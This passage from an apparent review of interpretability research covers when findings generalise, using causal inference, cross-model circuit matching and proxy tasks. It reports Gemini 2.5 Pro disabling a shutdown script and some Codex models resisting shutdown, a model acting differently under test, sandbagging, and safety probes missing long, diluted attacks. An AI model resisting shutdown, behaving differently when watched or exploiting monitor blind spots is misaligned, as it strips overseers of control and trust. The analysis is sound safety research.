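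The argument applies fully to claims about users. Whether an explanation improves decisions depends on who makes them, what they already know, how often the model is wrong and which mistakes matter most. Clinicians and online workers are different kinds of users, so a study of one group can't support a claim about the other without further evidence.

Harding's addition is most persuasive for claims that a system is safe enough, because these also involve a judgement about how much harm is acceptable and who should bear it. A developer who looked only at ordinary traffic would miss the Gemini probe's frequent false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, but security engineers would notice them immediately. Security engineers are hardly marginalised, and they can complain or switch to another product. People assessed with a similar system at a benefits office or hospital may be unable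 to do either, so the developer is less likely to learn about their experience unless the evaluation includes them.

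## Three accounts of when a finding carries over

Even if every test reflects a particular position and purpose, researchers still have to decide which differences between the test and the intended use matter. Three recent proposals offer ways to decide. Joshi and colleagues use the theory of causal inference, Sean Trott compares mechanisms across models, and a team at Google DeepMind judges methods by their results on tasks close to the real goal.

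### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers gather evidence on one question and make a claim about another. They sort questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | A positive answer supports | It does not support |
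|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal on this prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

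Association concerns P(y | h), the probability of refusal y when the activations happen to be h, while intervention concerns P(y | do(h)), the probability when researchers set the activations to h. These can differ widely. Suppose an earlier layer triggers refusal and also leaves a trace at the layer under study. The model might refuse 90% of prompts on which the trace appears, yet the refusal rate might stay at its usual 20% when researchers insert the trace.

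Counterfactuals depend on what one holds fixed. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when researchers remove the ordinary name mover heads. So whether the model would have failed on a given prompt without the ordinary heads depends on whether the backups are allowed to take over. Joshi and colleagues say that answering such a question requires an explicit model of what stays fixed, which standard activation patching doesn't provide.

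A finding higher on the ladder is not necessarily more general. A counterfactual claim needs stronger evidence than the other two kinds, but it may concern only a single prompt.

### Estimands and identifiability

An estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if known exactly. If the question is whether a layer controls refusal, the estimand might be the change in the refusal rate when researchers replace that layer's activations. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. A probe's accuracy does not identify the effect of replacing the activations, because a probe can be equally accurate on a layer that causes refusal and on one that contains information about refusal without causing it.

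The evidence often fits several explanations equally well, and Joshi and colleagues call such a group an equivalence class. They compare the explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

A finding may not transfer because explanations that fit the test data equally well can predict different results on other data. Suppose every angry text in a training set is about politics, and every political text is angry. A feature that tracks anger and a feature that tracks politics would fit this data equally well, but only the anger feature would respond to angry texts about football. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two, so researchers would need texts in which anger and topic vary separately.

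Some methods have a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. If the concepts vary enough across the pairs, the method recovers each one separately, though not their original order or scale. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention is still needed to show that the model uses the concepts.

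How much detail the evidence must establish also depends on the task. A method that mixes features together can still sort texts into two classes, as long as a straight boundary separates the classes. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires isolating the individual features.

### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, assigned a rung to the method behind each claim and a rung to the claim's wording. For example, activation patching counted as intervention, while calling something "the circuit" counted as counterfactual because it could imply that no other circuit would work. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. The rate was almost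 the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

The exact figure deserves little weight. Seven language models rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, and their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement about the wording fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. The raters also treated "may encode" as "encodes" and put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, although many authors use it to mean only that a probe can read something, and the paper's own checklist puts it on the lowest rung. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could take the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

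Careful causal wording doesn't rule out other kinds of overstatement. Joshi and colleagues cite the Gemini probe paper as a good example of matching claims to evidence, but its claim that probes outperform every language model tested is stronger than its results table supports.

### Reweighting a result for a new population

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a causal effect measured in one population can be computed for another, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, researchers measure the effect within subgroups and reweight it:

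P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here P refers to the study population, P* to the new population, and z to a subgroup. The effects within subgroups come from the study, and the size of each subgroup comes from the new population. The formula is valid if the effect within each subgroup is the same in both populations.

The same arithmetic works for a detector's miss rate. The Gemini probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. If 30% of the attacks on a new service come in long prompts, the probe should miss

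0.70 × 13.69% + 0.30 × 99.13% = 39.3%

If only 5% of attacks come in long prompts, it should miss 18.0%. A developer who knows roughly what share of attacks are long can therefore estimate the miss rate for many services from one test.

The formula fails if nobody measured one of the subgroups. If the researchers had tested only short attacks, the developer would know that these contribute 9.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, but long attacks could add anything from 0 to 30 points, for a total between 9.6% and 39.6%. The estimate from the full test is near the top of that range. Assuming that long attacks are missed as often as short ones would give 13.7%, about a third of that estimate.

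A less obvious failure occurs when the subgroups leave out something important. The long attacks in the Gemini test all contained short harmful passages, so the measured miss rate might not apply to a harmful request spread through a long document. The formula would still produce a number, with no sign that it was wrong. Choosing good subgroups requires some idea of why the detector fails. Length was a sensible choice for this probe because harmless tokens dilute the average.

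### Matching mechanisms across models

Reweighting works when the new population contains familiar cases in different proportions. Carrying a finding over to a new model is harder, because the new model's internal components may not correspond to those of the old one. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Researchers can't simply match attention heads by number, because heads within a layer have no natural order. The third head in one model has no special connection with the third head in another, even if both models learned from the same data.

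Trott proposes five ways in which components could correspond:

| Axis | What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have heads that copy names |
| Positional | Where it is | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | The heads receive input from heads that detect repetition |
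| Configurational | Its geometry | The heads' weights lie in a similar region |

Trott considers a functional match the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other axes describe which further details carry over, and a match on several of them would strengthen the case that the circuits are alike.

Trott also suggests two signs that a mechanism is likely to recur. First, it operates directly on tokens and helps with the model's training objective, instead of corresponding to an abstract human concept. Second, a simple version of it could support more abstract behaviour. Induction heads show both signs. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, these heads help the model predict "Potter". This helps predict almost any text, and similar heads may also help models learn from examples in a prompt, though researchers disagree about how directly.

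To test the framework, Trott studied attention heads that look mainly at the preceding token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. At 16 stages of training, Trott calculated each head's average attention to the preceding token:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the one before it.

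In all four model sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 from some starting points and in layer 4 from others.

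This is encouraging, but Trott acknowledges that it is an easy case. The models had closely related architectures and the same training data, and the study measured where the heads attend but didn't test what they contribute to predictions. It provides little evidence about whether a more complicated mechanism in Gemini would also exist in Claude.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that a finding can hold at one level of description and fail at another. They cite work in which circuits kept much the same algorithm across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. Separately trained SAEs can likewise learn different individual features that occupy the same subspace. A researcher might therefore expect to find induction heads in a new model without knowing where they are.

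One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model, leaving little need to predict them. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how all those models resemble one another. That is a good reason for scientists to want a theory, but a developer auditing a single model would probably just run the tool.

### Judging methods by stand-in tasks

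Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now pick a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a proxy task for that goal that they can attempt on current models. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use a model's internals.

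Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their leading example. The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the stand-in task was to suppress this behaviour in a current model. They say that, despite years of work on SAEs, the best method was steering with a direction taken from a single contrasting pair of prompts. In their account, this succeeded even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. They share Anthropic's concern that the direction may have included something besides test recognition.

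Their experience with SAEs is better evidence for the approach, because it involved tests with known answers. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but could not say what a somewhat lower error meant for any practical use. They learned more from testing SAE-based probes on unfamiliar data, where the advantage they had predicted mostly did not appear.

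While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Researchers investigated by simply reading its written reasoning, which led them to suspect that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. But Nanda and colleagues report that Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation for Gemini did not carry over to every model.

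The pragmatic approach usually has goals that concern future models, so it assumes that those models will resemble current ones. Nanda and colleagues believe that the first truly dangerous systems probably will. They demand a stronger justification for work on GPT-2 small and on artificial model organisms, because the quirks of such models may not generalise. The concern is reasonable, but they give no rule for deciding when a model is similar enough.

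### What success on a stand-in task proves

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal.

Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that a lie detector responds to deception or merely to an instruction to deceive. If every lie in the test follows such an instruction, a detector of either kind might have a 95% chance of passing. A pass then leaves the two explanations equally likely. The researcher now switches to a test made up of lies that nobody requested, which the instruction detector has only a 20% chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the detector responds to deception to

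0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%

Nanda and colleagues' post predates this criticism but suggests a good answer to it. They warn that a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a stand-in task could diverge from the goal, and to test on different data. They also count any falsifiable prediction as a stand-in task, so researchers can choose predictions that differ between rival explanations.

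A pragmatist can add that identifiability proofs rest on assumptions about the data, and someone still has to check whether those assumptions hold in practice. Joshi and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their framework can predict failures.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to find rival explanations that nobody has thought of yet. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely sympathetic review of the pragmatic approach, warns that a stand-in becomes more likely to diverge from the goal as researchers optimise for it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pursuing a metric displaces efforts to understand the model. If so, researchers would also lose a source of ideas about what might go wrong.

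Hu and colleagues offer a more practical way to find rivals, which is to distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden effect came partly from disturbing other circuits, so it was a poor guide to the region's own function. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component supposedly does, then predicting both what an intervention will change and what it will leave unchanged.

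For Sonnet 4.5, this suggests suppressing the same direction in situations the model already takes to be real. If the direction represents only the recognition of tests, suppressing it there should not increase misconduct.

### What each account implies about deception probes

Deception probes trained on a pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, did well when a prompt encouraged the model to lie, but often failed when it lied without being asked to.

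Using the causal account, a researcher could have concluded in advance that good results on requested lies were weak evidence about unrequested ones. The two instructions differ in more than the intention to deceive, so the training data can't establish what the probe detects. But the researcher could not have predicted from this account that some probes would score honest replies as more deceptive than lies, or that moving to another layer would reverse this.

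Trott's criteria apply to moving the method to a new model, but have little bearing on new kinds of lie within one model. Deception is an abstract human concept rather than a simple operation on tokens, so there is less reason to expect every model to represent it the same way. The near-chance result for sandbagging on Gemma 2 9B fits this, though it has other possible explanations.

On the pragmatic account, the early results would have looked promising, because hiding insider trading and deliberately failing a test both resemble the behaviour that worries developers. Researchers who followed the advice to test on different data would then have found the failures, including the reversed scores that neither of the other accounts would have predicted. The causal account would have helped them by suggesting they look first at lies told without any instruction to deceive.
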